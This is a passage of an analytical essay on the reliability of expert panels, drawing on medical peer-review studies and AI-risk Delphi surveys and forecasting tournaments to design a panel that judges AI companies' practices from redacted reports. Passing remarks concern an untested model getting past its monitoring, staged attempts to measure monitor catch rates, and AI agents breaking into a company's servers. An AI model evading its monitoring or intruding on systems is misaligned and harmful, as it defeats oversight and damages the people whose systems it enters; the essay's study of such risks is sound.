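*Validity of Criteria Used for Detecting Underuse of Coronary Revascularization* (1995) followed 671 patients who needed the heart procedure according to a panel's criteria. Of those who had it within a year, 9% died, compared with 16% of those who didn't. The study wasn't randomized, and doctors may have avoided operating on the frailest patients. The difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for the clinical and social risk factors they had recorded, but they couldn't adjust for others.

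Other reviews have been consistent without any visible link to quality. *Is There a Relationship Between Facility Peer Review Findings and Quality* (Ryder, Carey and colleagues, 2022) examined hospitals run by the US Veterans Health Administration, where doctors review their colleagues' cases. A hospital's review findings were strongly associated with its findings from the previous year but not with its scores on quality measures. The measures may miss things that reviewers notice. Still, judged by their stability alone, these reviews would have seemed much more informative than the quality measures suggest.

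A panel judging AI dangers could look reliable in the same way. If its members distrust one type of company and trust another, they will give stable verdicts, and a test of whether they judge the same case the same way twice will not detect the bias.

### Experts who perform the procedure they judge

*Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness* (Herrin, Etchason and colleagues, 1997) reanalysed ratings by a panel of three vascular surgeons and six other doctors. The panel had rated surgery for a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery, an operation that vascular surgeons perform. Across 782 scenarios, the surgeons' average rating for appropriateness was 5.1 and the other doctors' was 4.5. For 221 scenarios, the panel also rated whether the operation was necessary, meaning that it would be wrong not to offer it, and the surgeons averaged 6.8 and the other doctors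 5.8.

When specialties differ by even one point in their ratings, the verdict can depend on who is on the panel. Suppose an operation counts as necessary if its median necessity rating is at least 7, and every surgeon rates it 7 while every other doctor rates it 6. On a panel of nine with three surgeons, the median is 6 and the operation doesn't count as necessary. With five surgeons, the median is 7 and it does.

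*A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) compared judgments across more than 50 studies and found that doctors who perform a procedure tend to favour it. It also found that people whose work is subject to performance criteria tend to be more critical of those criteria than outsiders are. Apart from specialty, the review found little general evidence about which characteristics of participants matter.

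Employers may also influence experts' judgements. In a survey about coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, doctors at hospitals that offered the treatments it can lead to were more favourable to it in uncomplicated cases. Doctors employed by health maintenance organisations were less favourable. These organisations are insurers that pay for their members' care, so they save money when members have fewer procedures. Both groups' views matched their employers' financial interests, although the groups may also have treated different patients.

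These studies show that groups differ, but they don't show which group is right. Surgeons may overrate an operation because they earn their living from it, or other doctors may underrate it because they rarely see how well patients recover. The same doubt would apply to an AI engineer whose company uses models before testing is complete. The engineer may have stopped noticing the risk, or may know from experience which precautions work.

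Third Opinion excludes experts with ties to the reporter's type of organisation, which deals with the most obvious conflicts. But an expert with no such ties may still have helped run a similar practice elsewhere. Excluding everyone with that experience could leave a panel that doesn't know how these systems work in daily use. I favour a mixed panel in which each expert states whether they have worked under the practice in question. The organisers can then publish separate median ratings for experts who have and experts who haven't. Herrin and colleagues warn that a single summary rating can hide marked disagreement between such groups. In their case, that disagreement explained why the panel's ratings differed from the surgeons' own guidelines.

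### Single reviewers and preventable deaths

Judging a real patient's file is harder than rating a tidy scenario, because the reviewer has to work out what happened as well as whether it was acceptable. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) analysed two sets of such reviews. In the British set, 22 experienced hospital doctors made 653 reviews of 191 deaths, and in the American set, 13 doctors made 383 reviews of 111 deaths. The reviewers had trained on practice files and followed a form covering each part of the record.

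The reviewers still agreed poorly. The *reliability* of a single review, meaning the share of variation in ratings that reflected differences between cases, was 0.27 in Britain and about 0.23 in the United States. The rest of the variation came from some reviewers being harsher than others and from inconsistency the researchers couldn't explain.

More reviews help. If one review has reliability *r*, the average of *n* reviews has reliability

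*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This gives the following figures for a panel of five and for the number of reviews needed to reach 0.8, a common standard:

| Reliability of one review | Average of five reviews | Reviews needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.45 | 25 |
| 0.27 | 0.65 | 11 |
| 0.35 | 0.73 | 8 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 4 |

Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies and found that reviewers' agreement on whether a death was preventable had kappas of 0.10 to 0.50. They calculated that with a kappa of 0.35, a hospital would need 8 to 17 reviews of a case before it could confidently impose sanctions or change how it treats patients. Third Opinion's question is different, but a panel of three or five experts is small by this standard.

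The formula above seems more optimistic than Clemen and Winkler's limit on what extra experts can add because it treats whatever reviewers have in common as a true signal. If they all overlook the same problem, more reviews will measure their shared mistake more precisely. A study that only compares reviewers with each other can't show whether they agree because they are right or because they made the same mistake.

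Unreliable reviews also make rare events look more common than they are. In both the British and American sets, 9% of reviews rated the death as probably or definitely preventable. After the researchers corrected for reviewers' inconsistency, fewer than 1% of deaths were more likely than not to have been preventable. The share fell because a very high rating often comes from a harsh reviewer or a stray judgment, and other reviewers of the same file give lower ratings. Most estimates of preventable deaths rely on one to three reviewers per case, and Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) warn that ignoring this kind of error can seriously distort them.

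A similar correction would apply to a lone alarming verdict. Suppose experts' probabilities of danger average 10% across many redacted reports, a single verdict has a reliability of 0.27, and one expert says 80% about a new report. A rough estimate of what a large group of similar experts would say on average is

0.27 × 80% + 0.73 × 10% ≈ 29%

This is far below 80% but above a warning threshold of 1/6. It also assumes that this expert is no better informed than the others.

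Reviewers agree more on simpler questions. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* describes a hospital committee that reviewed the same records twice. Its two sets of judgments matched well on whether care had harmed the patient, but only fairly on whether the harm was preventable. In *Peer review of the quality of care*, reviewers agreed more about how patients had fared than about how well clinicians had managed them, partly because reviewers with different professional training had different biases. An AI panel should expect more agreement on whether anyone had tested the monitoring than on whether using the model without that test was reckless. It can ask both questions, but it shouldn't treat agreement on the first as a reason to trust its answer to the second.

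### Summaries written by an intermediary

One Canadian study came especially close to the procedure for a redacted report, because the doctors who rated the deaths never saw the full files. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017) examined all 480 deaths at an Ottawa hospital over three months. A doctor and a nurse separately read each file and summarised what had happened. If anything was unclear, the nurse interviewed the staff involved. A second doctor merged the summaries into one, which included every aspect of care that could have been better but no statement on whether the care was appropriate. Four doctors then read the merged summary and rated how preventable the death was on a scale from 0 to 100.

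Despite careful preparation, the reliability of a single reviewer was only 0.14. The paper gives 0.68 for the average of four reviewers, but the formula above gives 0.39, so the higher figure is doubtful. Reliability may have been low partly because 80% of the ratings were exactly 0, which left few differences between cases for the reviewers to agree on. The zeros are also mildly reassuring, since a summary that collects every flaw in a patient's care could easily have made the reviewers too suspicious.

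The researchers used a statistical model to sort the deaths into two groups according to the pattern of ratings. The model put about 8% of deaths in a "possibly preventable" group. A single reviewer gave a rating above 50 to only 25% of the deaths in that group, and to 0.6% of the others. If reviewers err independently, as the model assumes, the choice of rule for four reviewers makes an enormous difference:

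| Rule for raising the alarm | Share of possibly preventable deaths caught | Share of other deaths flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One given reviewer rates above 50 | 25% | 0.6% |
| At least one of four does | 68% | 2.4% |
| At least three of four do | 5% | Almost none |

A majority vote would miss nearly every case. For a rare danger that most experts overlook, one expert's concern should be enough to trigger a closer look, provided that false alarms are as rare as the study's estimate of 0.6%. That estimate is quite uncertain, because its margin of error allows a far higher rate. If the true rate were 10%, 34% of the other deaths would be flagged by at least one of four reviewers.

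These percentages also don't measure accuracy in the usual sense. The model used the reviewers' own ratings to infer which deaths were possibly preventable, and nobody knew the true answers. If the summaries left out a problem, neither the reviewers nor the model could detect it.

### Would the harm have happened anyway?

In the Ottawa study, the model classified 31 deaths as possibly preventable. In just five of these cases, at least half the reviewers thought the patient would probably have been alive three months later with error-free care. In four of those five, the hospital itself could have helped prevent the death. Most of the other patients were so ill that better care would have gained them little time.

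Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer had found a similar drop in 2001. Kobewka and colleagues report that the estimated rate of preventable deaths in that study fell drastically, to 0.5%, once Hayward and Hofer had corrected for disagreement between reviewers and excluded patients who would soon have died anyway. An article from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) objected that this figure was irrelevant to safety. It argued that people analyse accidents to protect the next patient, whether the last one would have lived for three hours or three years.

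Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. Hayward and Hofer's figure helps estimate how much life patients lose to medical errors. The objection is right for someone deciding whether to change a practice. An AI company might leave a model unmonitored for a month in which the model does nothing wrong. Monitoring would have prevented no harm that month, but leaving models unmonitored could still be dangerous. If the intermediary asks whether a precaution "would have made a difference", some experts may answer about that month and others about the practice in general, so the question should specify which.

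### When discussion only makes two reviewers agree

Hospitals often ask reviewers to discuss a patient's record, hoping to make their judgments more reliable. In a study of 95 records of patients who had suffered serious complications, 13 doctors made 741 reviews. They first judged each record alone, then discussed it in pairs and rated it again. Because different pairs discussed the same records, the researchers could check whether doctors who came to agree more with their partners also agreed more with other pairs.

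| Reliability of the judgment | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Whether care caused the problem, within pairs | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Whether care caused the problem, across pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Overall quality of care, within pairs | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Overall quality of care, across pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |

After two doctors discussed a file, they agreed with each other much more, but hardly any more with another pair who had discussed the same file. Even before discussion, partners' judgements were closer to each other's than to those of other doctors, probably because working together had given them similar standards. Dalkey's students had also converged faster than they improved, but this study used practising doctors and real cases.

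An organiser with six experts could learn more from two separate groups of three than from one group of six. If both groups reach similar verdicts after separate discussions, the verdict depends less on who was in each group. If the members of each group agree with one another but the two groups reach opposite verdicts, the organiser knows not to trust the agreement within either group.

Which cases get a second review also matters. *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, an English study with 67 reviewers, sent doctors to hospitals with which they had no previous connection. To reduce false positives, reviewers had to discuss with an expert colleague every death that seemed at all avoidable. That is a sensible precaution, but it can't correct a reviewer who misses a problem. If missing a dangerous AI practice is five times as bad as raising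 a false alarm, a panel should also get a second opinion on some of the cases where it finds no danger.

### Reports written after an accident

Kobewka and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers may have had *hindsight bias*. The reviewers knew that every patient had died, which could make a minor error look like the cause. This bias would have raised the estimate of preventable deaths, so correcting for it would strengthen the conclusion that such deaths were rare. But when a panel reads about an AI practice after an accident, the same bias would make it more likely to judge the practice dangerous.

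The accident is real evidence of danger, so the panel can't ignore it. Suppose 10% of practices are dangerous, and that within a year 20% of dangerous practices and 2% of safe ones lead to an accident. The accident then has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the probability of danger from 10% to 53%. But an expert can mistakenly count the accident twice, as a fingerprint examiner might do with a confession. If knowing about the accident also makes the expert read a neutral description of the safeguards as alarming, and so give it a likelihood ratio of 3 instead of 1, the expert's estimate rises to 77%.

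As in linear sequential unmasking, the intermediary can wait to tell the experts about the accident until they have given a verdict. If the accident is the only evidence of how the safeguards failed, this won't work, but the intermediary can at least ask the experts which precautions they would have considered adequate the day before it happened.

A year without an accident can mislead experts in the other direction. With the same figures, an accident-free year has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.98, so it lowers the probability of danger only from 10% to 8.3%. An employee who reports that colleagues have used an untested model for a year "and nothing has gone wrong" has therefore told the panel very little about whether the practice is safe.

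## Panels and surveys of experts on AI risk

Researchers have begun to use the Delphi method and the IDEA protocol to estimate the dangers of AI. The panels described here estimated the risk from AI in general, or from a model that did not exist yet. None judged a particular company's practice from a redacted report, and most of their answers can't yet be checked against events. The panels do show how AI experts behave when asked for a probability of harm, including how easily they misunderstand the question.

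### A Delphi study of 272 experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 types of risk, from fraud to AI systems pursuing goals of their own. Experts estimated severity only for the types they said they knew about, so 34 to 163 people rated each one. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons given for them.

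For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The experts did this for two scenarios: "business as usual", in which companies and governments add no further safeguards against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

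| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or hacking | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI concentrating power in few hands | 18.0% | 11% |
| Developers or states racing each other | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it was still above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24.

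Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The experts specialise in AI risk but have no record of accurate forecasts. They were also rating the dangers they work on, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than colleagues who don't.

The definition of catastrophe makes the numbers harder to interpret. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial run because some harms already cost more than that every year. If an expert added up losses over five years, a harm costing a little over $20 billion a year would still pass the new threshold. Another expert might have pictured a million deaths and given the same risk a much lower probability.

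Combining the 18 figures into one would also be a mistake, because the result depends on how correlated the risks are. For 18 catastrophes that each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85% if they were independent and 10% if they always happened together. The researchers think the risks are probably correlated, but nobody asked the experts how strongly.

The experts also rated, on five-point scales, how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible those groups are for dealing with it. They agreed most at the extremes. They reached consensus, defined as more than 60% of experts choosing the median answer, on 81% of the vulnerability ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". This difference is partly arithmetic, because a median of 5 on a five-point scale means that at least half of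 the experts chose 5, while a median of 3 can occur when hardly anyone chose 3.

On severity, the experts disagreed most about how likely a catastrophe is. That question is closer to what a panel on a worrying AI practice has to judge. Its members might readily agree on who would be hurt and who should prevent the harm, but disagree widely on how likely it is.

### Two groups with the same material

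An organiser who runs only one panel can't see how a second would have answered. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot that allows the comparison. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, asked cyber security experts how likely a criminal gang would be to create working malware with the help of a language model. Professional forecasters in another study had put the chance without a model at 25%.

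The organisers told the experts how capable the model was by naming the hardest puzzle it could solve from Cybench, a collection of hacking exercises. They repeated the question for five puzzles of increasing difficulty. They divided the experts into two groups, splitting up people from the same employer. Both groups received the same documents and followed a very short version of the IDEA protocol. For each puzzle, they had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise their estimates.

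Murray and colleagues published the individual answers, which give these group averages:

| Time the fastest human team took on the puzzle | Group A, before and after discussion | Group B, before and after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30%, 28% | 42%, 27% |
| 42 minutes | 43%, 42% | 27%, 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40%, 39% | 30%, 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 52%, 58% | 34%, 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 72% | 38%, 38% |

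After discussion, the groups were one percentage point apart on the easiest puzzle and 34 points apart on the hardest. On the hardest, the three experts still in group A gave final answers of 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two still in group B both said 38%.

Group A concluded that a model able to solve such hard puzzles would greatly help gangs, because many of them lack technical skill. Group B concluded that success on the puzzles means little, because they are isolated exercises and real malware work is messy. Both arguments are reasonable, and either group could have thought of both.

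Either group alone would have seemed to give a clear answer. An organiser who recruited only group A would have reported 72%, with estimates spanning five points, while one who recruited only group B would have reported 38%, with no disagreement. The mean of all five answers is 58%, which is 12 points from the nearest expert's estimate. A single panel may therefore present the outcome of its own discussion as the view of experts in general.

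Discussion may not have caused the split. The groups' first estimates for the second puzzle were already 43% and 27%, when they had discussed only the first puzzle. In groups this small, the more cautious people may have ended up together by chance. But one member of group B wrote that the discussion had changed what they looked for, from how hard a puzzle was to how closely it resembled a real network. The pattern also matches the hospital study in which doctors came to agree more with their partners but hardly any more with doctors in other pairs.

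The pilot also shows that experts can easily misread a question. Nine people attended, two left after the first hour, and the organisers discarded the answers of two others who had misinterpreted what they were estimating. The organisers confirmed the mistake only by talking to people after the workshop. Other participants asked what defences the target had, how long the gang had to succeed, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or just once. Some answered with slightly different assumptions. Some also felt inclined to raise their estimate for each new puzzle simply because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

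A redacted report leaves far more room for such differences. The intermediary could ask each expert to restate the question and list the assumptions behind their answer. This would take a few minutes and might have saved two of the nine experts' answers here.

### Why experts disagree more about counts

SaferAI later ran a slower and more careful panel, which Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) describe in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They approached 43 cyber security experts, and nine took part. The experts made estimates in their own time, met online for a discussion led by superforecasters, and then estimated again. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, they estimated probabilities, such as the chance that a step in the attack succeeds, and quantities, such as the number of attackers, how often each one attacks and how much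 damage a successful attack does.

The experts' answers varied much more for quantities than for probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined model became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a number of attackers has no such limit.

When experts estimate harm by multiplying several quantities, their disagreements about each quantity multiply too. For example, two experts might put the chance that an attack succeeds at 30% and 40%. If the second expert's figures for the number of attackers, yearly attempts per attacker and damage per successful attack are each three times the first's, their estimates of total yearly harm differ by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 4/3, or 36, even though they nearly agree about the probability.

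A verdict expressed as a probability can also depend on an unstated count. Suppose that each person using the untested model has a 0.01% chance per year of setting off a break-in, independently of the others. The chance of a break-in within the year is then 0.05% with five users and 18% with two thousand. Two experts could agree about the danger from each user and still give very different verdicts if the report omits the number of users and they assume different ones.

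Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, since being far from everyone else is a reason to be less certain. The correlation between range width and distance from the average, calculated separately for each expert, varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts adjusted their uncertainty sensibly and others hardly did at all. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline they were supposed to start from, and may have overlooked that baseline.

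Both panels considered models that are now far behind the best ones. At the time of the pilot, the best models reliably solved Cybench puzzles that had taken the fastest human team up to about half an hour, and the experts thought this raised the gang's chance of success by 5 to 10 percentage points. In early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, solved about 20% of the puzzles, and by October its successor Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% to 60%. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into a real target, Hugging Face's servers.

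The numbers from these panels are therefore a record of what experts thought at the time. The dispute between groups A and B has stayed more relevant, because it was about whether puzzle scores show what a model can do in a real attack, and higher scores on the same puzzles don't settle that question.

### Specialists and superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and asked specialists and superforecasters about threats to humanity, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The 169 participants also tried to persuade one another, but the two groups remained far apart on AI. The median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

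Nobody can score those answers yet, but the tournament also included short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose outcomes were known by September 2025. Four of them concerned AI's performance on tests, and in each case AI did better than most participants had expected:

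| What happened | Probability given by specialists | Probability given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score it reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score it reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

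The specialists were clearly less wrong about AI, but the superforecasters were closer on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. Both groups also expected machines to be removing more carbon dioxide from the air than they were, and the specialists overestimated by more. The specialists expected faster change in both fields, which made their forecasts better on AI but worse on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

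Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median of many forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. These results support combining experts' answers and showing a panel the trend before asking for a forecast.

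### Whether near-term accuracy shows whom to believe

Short-term accuracy in the tournament has so far not shown whose long-term views to trust. The organisers had hoped it would, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero.

One reason may be that the short-term questions tested a different skill. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly, so people who expected little change scored well. Their scores are weak evidence that they would recognise an exception. People who expected rapid progress scored well on the AI questions, but someone can expect rapid progress and still think that AI will be safe.

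In a later comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute had forecasters predict the result of a 2025 randomised trial by Active Site, which measured how much access to language models improves people's skills in a biology laboratory. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. The specialists' advantage on AI tests therefore didn't carry over to what people could do with AI in a laboratory.

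Such a trial also provides the kind of evidence that groups A and B lacked, since it measures what people achieve with a model instead of what the model scores on a test. After learning the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their estimates moved closer together. But they had also seen one another's forecasts, so some of the agreement may have come from people moving towards the group.

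Even a long wait would provide little evidence about which experts were right about the gravest dangers. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

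Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year and another puts it at 1.5%, and ten years pass without one. The first had given that outcome a 97% chance and the second 86%. Someone who trusted both equally at the start should now favour the first by only 53% to 47%.

The two figures in the biology study are conditional verdicts, and they show why such verdicts are useful. Leading models have since outperformed expert virologists on a troubleshooting test, so a reader can turn to the higher estimate without consulting the specialists again. Some of the specialists might still have answered differently had they known the ability was real rather than hypothetical.

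### How quickly the answers change

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy research, and superforecasters every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and now repeats some of its questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 and the following spring on how much AI will matter by 2040. The scale runs to 10, and 8 means a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

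The superforecasters moved towards the experts, and the gap between the groups more than halved. This shift is consistent with the superforecasters having underestimated AI progress in the tournament, but they may still be less worried than the experts. In the same survey, about 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with about 58% of experts.

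Forecasts can go out of date within weeks. The survey also asked about a measure from the evaluator METR, which estimates the length of software task, in hours of work for a human expert, that an AI model can complete 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four fifths of the growth the experts expected by December had already happened.

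Third Opinion's answers can take weeks, so an expert who assumes that the reporter's company has a typical model could be describing an old one by the time the verdict arrives. For this reason, the verdict should state what the expert assumed the model could do.

### How wording changes the answer

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a white paper on the project of the same name, originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. But the survey's misleading question had actually asked what percentage of the panel's members would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description.

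The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why the difference matters. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. The expert also thinks the panel has a 90% chance of calling progress rapid if it is, and a 20% chance of calling it rapid if it isn't. The probability that the panel says "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36

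which is well above the expert's own 23%. A percentage of members is different again. One expert may be certain that the panel will split 23 to 77, while another sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would expect 23% of members to choose it.

At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the text, but defended asking about the panel's future opinion because it can score those answers in 2030. It also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that one faulty question did not invalidate the rest. As titotal suggests, a survey can ask both questions, one to learn what experts believe and the other to score them.

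A panel on AI practices can be asked whether a practice is dangerous or whether fully informed reviewers would conclude that it is. If the organisers define danger as the reviewers' conclusion, an expert who thinks those reviewers often raise false alarms should give a higher number than their own probability of danger. A third question is what share of reviewers would call the practice unsafe, and the answer is not a probability that the practice is dangerous.

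The options in a question can also distort the answers. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake about "rapid" progress, objects that even the survey's "slow" scenario was ambitious. It included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Respondents who expected less progress than that had no slower scenario to choose.

Saeri and colleagues had a related problem when they asked experts about harm to AI systems themselves. Their scale described harm to people, property and institutions, so they told experts to adapt the column on human rights. Many found this difficult, and some said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question. The researchers left those ratings out of their main charts and warned readers not to take the low scores as a judgment that the issue is unimportant. Experts judging a redacted report likewise need somewhere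 to write down worries that don't fit the form, or the panel may take their low ratings to mean they saw little danger.

### Averages that hide two camps

The same mean can come from a group that roughly agrees or from one split into two camps. The Delphi study's mean of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities would result if every expert said about 21.5%, but also if 30% of experts said 60% and the rest said 5%. A panel of five drawn from the split group could average anywhere from 5% to 60%, depending on who accepted the invitation.

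The two groups in the SaferAI pilot look like camps of this kind, but five people are too few to show whether the profession as a whole is divided the same way. The 2022 tournament involved many more people, and months of argument did not close the gap between its specialists and superforecasters. Surveys of AI experts also find a wide range of views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that experts expect major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about their speed and scale. A wide range doesn't by itself prove there are camps, since opinions can be spread evenly across it.

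Experts' reasons for disagreeing matter more than the gap between their numbers. If they disagree about what a kind of evidence can prove, as groups A and B did, more evidence of that kind won't resolve the disagreement. Recruiting from both sides at least keeps the panel's verdict from depending on which side the organisers happened to know.

### Scarce expertise and missing ground truth

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to build numerical models of AI risk. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent view of SaferAI's methods, but it discusses their weaknesses openly.

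The participants said that few people have deep knowledge of a field such as virology or hacking, and that fewer still also understand AI development. They thought that meaningful estimates required both kinds of knowledge. SaferAI's recruitment supports this, since only nine of the 43 people it approached for its later panel took part. A panel on a redacted report has even fewer people to choose from, because it must exclude anyone with ties to the company.

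Superforecasters could fill some of the places on a panel. The participants were unsure whether this would work for very technical questions, such as how much a particular ability helps with one step of a cyberattack. The laboratory trial is somewhat encouraging, but it was a single study in another field. On a mixed panel, specialists could explain the mechanism and superforecasters could use the explanation to estimate a probability, though nobody seems to have tested this on redacted reports.

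Checking the experts' answers is the harder problem. Engineers can compare a model of flood risk with records of past floods, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes, which the estimates are meant to help prevent. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI was involved. As AI becomes common in hacking, it will also get harder to measure how often attacks succeed without it. The 25% baseline in the SaferAI pilot would be hard to estimate again today.

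Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a risk model when nobody can check the whole. For example, a trial can measure how much an AI model helps beginners with one step of an attack, and researchers can compare the result with what experts predicted for that step. A panel could split its verdict on early internal use in the same way. If one expert thinks the monitoring would catch 90% of attempts and another thinks 30%, someone at the company could stage 20 attempts and count how many it catches.

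The workshop participants also wanted modellers to record the assumptions behind each number and to revise the number when an assumption fails, rather than on a fixed date. For the untested model, the record might include the experts' assumption that it could not get past its monitoring. If the reporter later sees the model get past it, the experts' verdict no longer applies, even if it is only a week old.

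## Language models as panel members

Researchers have tried using language models as panellists because the models cost very little and are available at any hour. Human experts are scarce and slow, and most of those SaferAI approached for its larger cyber study didn't take part.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used one language model to run an entire Delphi study. The model played five experts, including a network defender, a malware analyst and a compliance officer. It also played the mediator, who gave the five an anonymous summary of their private estimates and reasons before they revised them. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to repeat SaferAI's small pilot took five minutes and cost $1.69.

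Since nobody knows the answers to most questions about AI risk, Lorenz and Fritz first tested the method on AI systems' scores on hacking tests, which they could check. They used Cybench and two others, BountyBench (40 flaws in real software) and CyberGym (1,507 known vulnerabilities). They hid one score at a time, showed the panel the rest, and asked it to estimate the missing one. Panels played by GPT-5.1 and by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other systems' scores was off by 12 to 20 points.

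The models had not simply memorised the scores, because their errors were about three to four times as large when Lorenz and Fritz asked for the Cybench scores without showing them any other scores. But this test used a single round with no mediator, so it shows that the first estimates were good, not whether the Delphi step improved them. The simulated experts also judged their own uncertainty poorly. Their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

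### Hiding the names

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated the test with less information, which approximately measures how much accuracy is lost to redaction. In the version with the least information, the panel received only numbers and labels such as "Model J", without the systems' names or any description of the benchmark. Other versions described the benchmark but hid the systems, or named the systems but hid the benchmark. The table gives the correlation between the panel's estimates and the true scores, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated.

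| Benchmark | Systems and benchmark hidden | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| CyberGym | −0.40 | 0.92 |
| BountyBench (within each type of task) | 0.30 | 0.71 |

Most of the gain came from naming the systems. Describing the benchmark alone made hardly any difference. One simulated expert's reasoning shows why. Without names, it could only place a score of 32.5% among the other scores. When the systems were named, it ranked GPT-4o below two Claude models and above OpenAI's o3-mini, and settled on about 30%.

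The negative correlations are probably a side effect of hiding one score at a time. Suppose three systems scored 10%, 20% and 60%, and a panel that knows nothing else guesses the average of the two scores it can see. Its guesses are 40%, 35% and 15%, the reverse of the true order. Cooke complained of the same effect in tests of performance weighting. A panel with no other information would therefore be expected to score below zero here, so the rise to 0.97 somewhat exaggerates how much the names helped.

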